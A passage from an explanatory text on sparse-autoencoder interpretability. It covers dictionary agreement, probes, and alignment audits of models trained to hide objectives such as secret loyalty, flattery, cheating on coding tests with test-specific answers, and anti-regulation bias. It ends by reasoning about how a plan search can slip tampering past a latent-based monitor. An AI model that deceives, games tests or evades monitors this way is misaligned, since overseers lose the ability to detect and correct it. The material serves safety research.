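| A single latent covers most pregnancy notes | True in five |
| Recall of the main latents on notes that say "pregnant" | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Recall of the main latents on indirect notes | 0.35 to 0.88 |
| Overlap between the subspaces of two dictionaries | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Accuracy of the probe on reconstructions (0.97 on real activations) | 0.93 to 0.96 in eight, 0.78 in one |
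| Share of pregnancy notes where the model advises against ibuprofen (92% normally) | 30% to 41% after the change, 90% to 92% in the control |

The auditor can report that the activations carry information about pregnancy and that the model's advice depends on it, because both claims held with all nine dictionaries. The claim that the model has "a pregnancy feature" held with only five, so the auditor shouldn't report it. One dictionary's poor probe result suggests that it omits part of the information, so the lack of a pregnancy latent in that dictionary wouldn't be evidence that the model ignores pregnancy.

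The report should also list the types of note the auditor tested, because agreement between the dictionaries on those types is not evidence about others. As a further control, the auditor could check whether the change in activations also affects advice unrelated to pregnancy. If it does, the subspace contains more than the claim covers.

### Reading a list or asking one question

Much of the result in this example came from the probe, which can be trained without a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probing with and without a dictionary on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and compared it with five ordinary methods that used the model's activations directly.

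To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries all available methods and picks the one that does best on separate validation data, then tested whether adding latents to the choices improved the final score. In ordinary conditions, the researcher would have picked latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would have fallen slightly. Latents also brought no consistent gain when examples were few, classes were very uneven or labels contained random errors.

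The gain other researchers reported may have come from a weak baseline. A classifier that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text beat ordinary methods on 19.6% of tasks when those methods used only the last token. After Kantamneni and colleagues added a probe that also used the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

Some latents' labels were also misleading. One latent, labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and the AUC fell to 0.64. Another latent detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label referred to names of researchers and scientific authors, so anyone searching the feature inventory for Italy would have missed it.

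Google DeepMind's results support the same conclusion. A linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even with new jailbreaks (AUC above 0.999). No single latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the dictionary failed to learn the concept or "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of the model's own concepts.

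They therefore gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They think it's unclear whether a set of "true concepts" exists, and that a tool with known faults is still worth having if it helps with an important task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this pragmatic approach as one of six research orientations, alongside an ambitious one that aims for complete understanding. Barez and colleagues also count the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. A pragmatist can accept the whole argument from plurality, because the approach doesn't require a unique list.

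Targeted questions have their own weakness, because a probe learns from people's labels, including their mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels in a sample. One latent that fires on ungrammatical text did considerably better than an ordinary probe on the sentences that were mislabelled according to the vote. The probe resembles the human simulator, which also copies people's mistakes. The latent was not trained to reproduce the labels, so it was less likely to copy the mistakes in them.

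The advantage was limited. Measured against the vote, the latent's overall accuracy was about the same as the probe's, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The vote may also have been wrong on some sentences. The researchers had used the labels to pick this latent out of about a million, so the labels still influenced the result.

Probes are also limited to concepts that researchers have thought to test. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a classifier could have done well by detecting punctuation. They removed this difference before the final comparison, which helped the probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset faults by checking where an ordinary probe responded most strongly, so latents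 weren't the only way to find them.

### Finding leads in an audit

In an alignment audit, investigators look for a model's hidden objectives or behaviours, including those that nobody thought to ask about. Researchers test auditing methods on models they have trained to conceal something. In an early example, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a model gave hints about the word "smile" without ever writing it. A latent for that word fired strongly on many tokens of the hints.

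In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. They gave a smaller model, the auditor, a conversation along with either descriptions of the active latents or the words closest to the latents' directions. They scored each latent by multiplying its average activation by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is the share of tokens on which it fires, so that latents that fire on everything would not fill the list. A latent with an activation of 1 that fires on 0.1% of tokens scores 6.9, while one with an activation of 3 that fires on half of all tokens scores 2.1.

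This information usually helped the auditor. Latents from the original model, before it learned the secret, barely helped, so the clues came from the secret knowledge. But a simpler method that doesn't look inside the model worked better. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender.

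Latents did worse when someone asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without retrieving the secret, so its activations contain it in only some of the conversations. In the others, no dictionary would show the secret, and even nine dictionaries that agreed would give the wrong impression that the model doesn't know it.

A larger test gave a less favourable result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. Giving the agent access to latents helped little overall. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target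 model to continue, raised the success rate to 58%.

Latents did help the agent in one case, where a model was critical of proposals to regulate AI. Without them, the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs. Latents related to AI governance and to criticism of government led it to ask about specific policies, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. In another case, latents about programming competitions fired in a model that cheated on coding problems by writing answers for specific tests. Despite this clue, the agent asked only general questions about coding and never guessed the behaviour.

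Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in a similar exercise, three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective in a model that Marks and colleagues built in 2025. The teams used auditing tools, but their success doesn't show how much latents contributed.

AuditBench, which several Anthropic researchers co-wrote, treats latents as one source of clues among many. Google DeepMind's team kept using sparse autoencoders to explore data and puzzling behaviour after reducing its research on them. In a later review, Lewis Smith also describes them as a tool for exploration rather than for finding a model's true variables. A latent used this way doesn't have to reappear in other dictionaries. It only has to suggest a question. The investigator can check the answer by other means, so a misleading latent just wastes some time.

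### Why average usefulness isn't enough for the worst case

Lewis Smith asks whether we want "existence proofs or exhaustive guarantees" from a feature list. The audits needed only existence proofs. Once an investigator has shown that a model is biased against regulation, it doesn't matter that another dictionary would have missed the clue. Protecting the diamond in the vault requires something closer to an exhaustive guarantee, because its owner wants to know that no tampering has gone undetected. Tampering could be missed if the dictionary lacks a latent for it.

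Search makes the problem worse. Suppose a monitor that uses latents detects 99% of the plans that would replace the diamond with a convincing fake. If the system's search considers 1,000 such plans and discards those the monitor detects, about 10 remain. The system may then choose one of these because the video looks perfect and the monitor raises no alarm. A search that only rejects plans that look bad can lead to this, even if it isn't aimed at deceiving anyone.

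The cases a dictionary misses are also unlikely to be a random sample. A dictionary is especially likely to miss a new method of tampering, because rare concepts often lack their own latent and a general "tampering" latent may have split into latents for known methods. If the model recognises the tampering only tacitly, there may be no latent for it in any dictionary.

Using several dictionaries helps only with the failures they don't share, and dictionaries trained with the same objective on similar text have similar failures. If nine dictionaries each missed 1% of plans independently, the chance that all nine missed a given plan would be one in a billion billion. If a tenth of each dictionary's misses were instead common to all nine, every dictionary would miss the same 0.1% of plans. A search through 1,000 plans would then have a 63% chance of including at least one that none of the nine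 detects.
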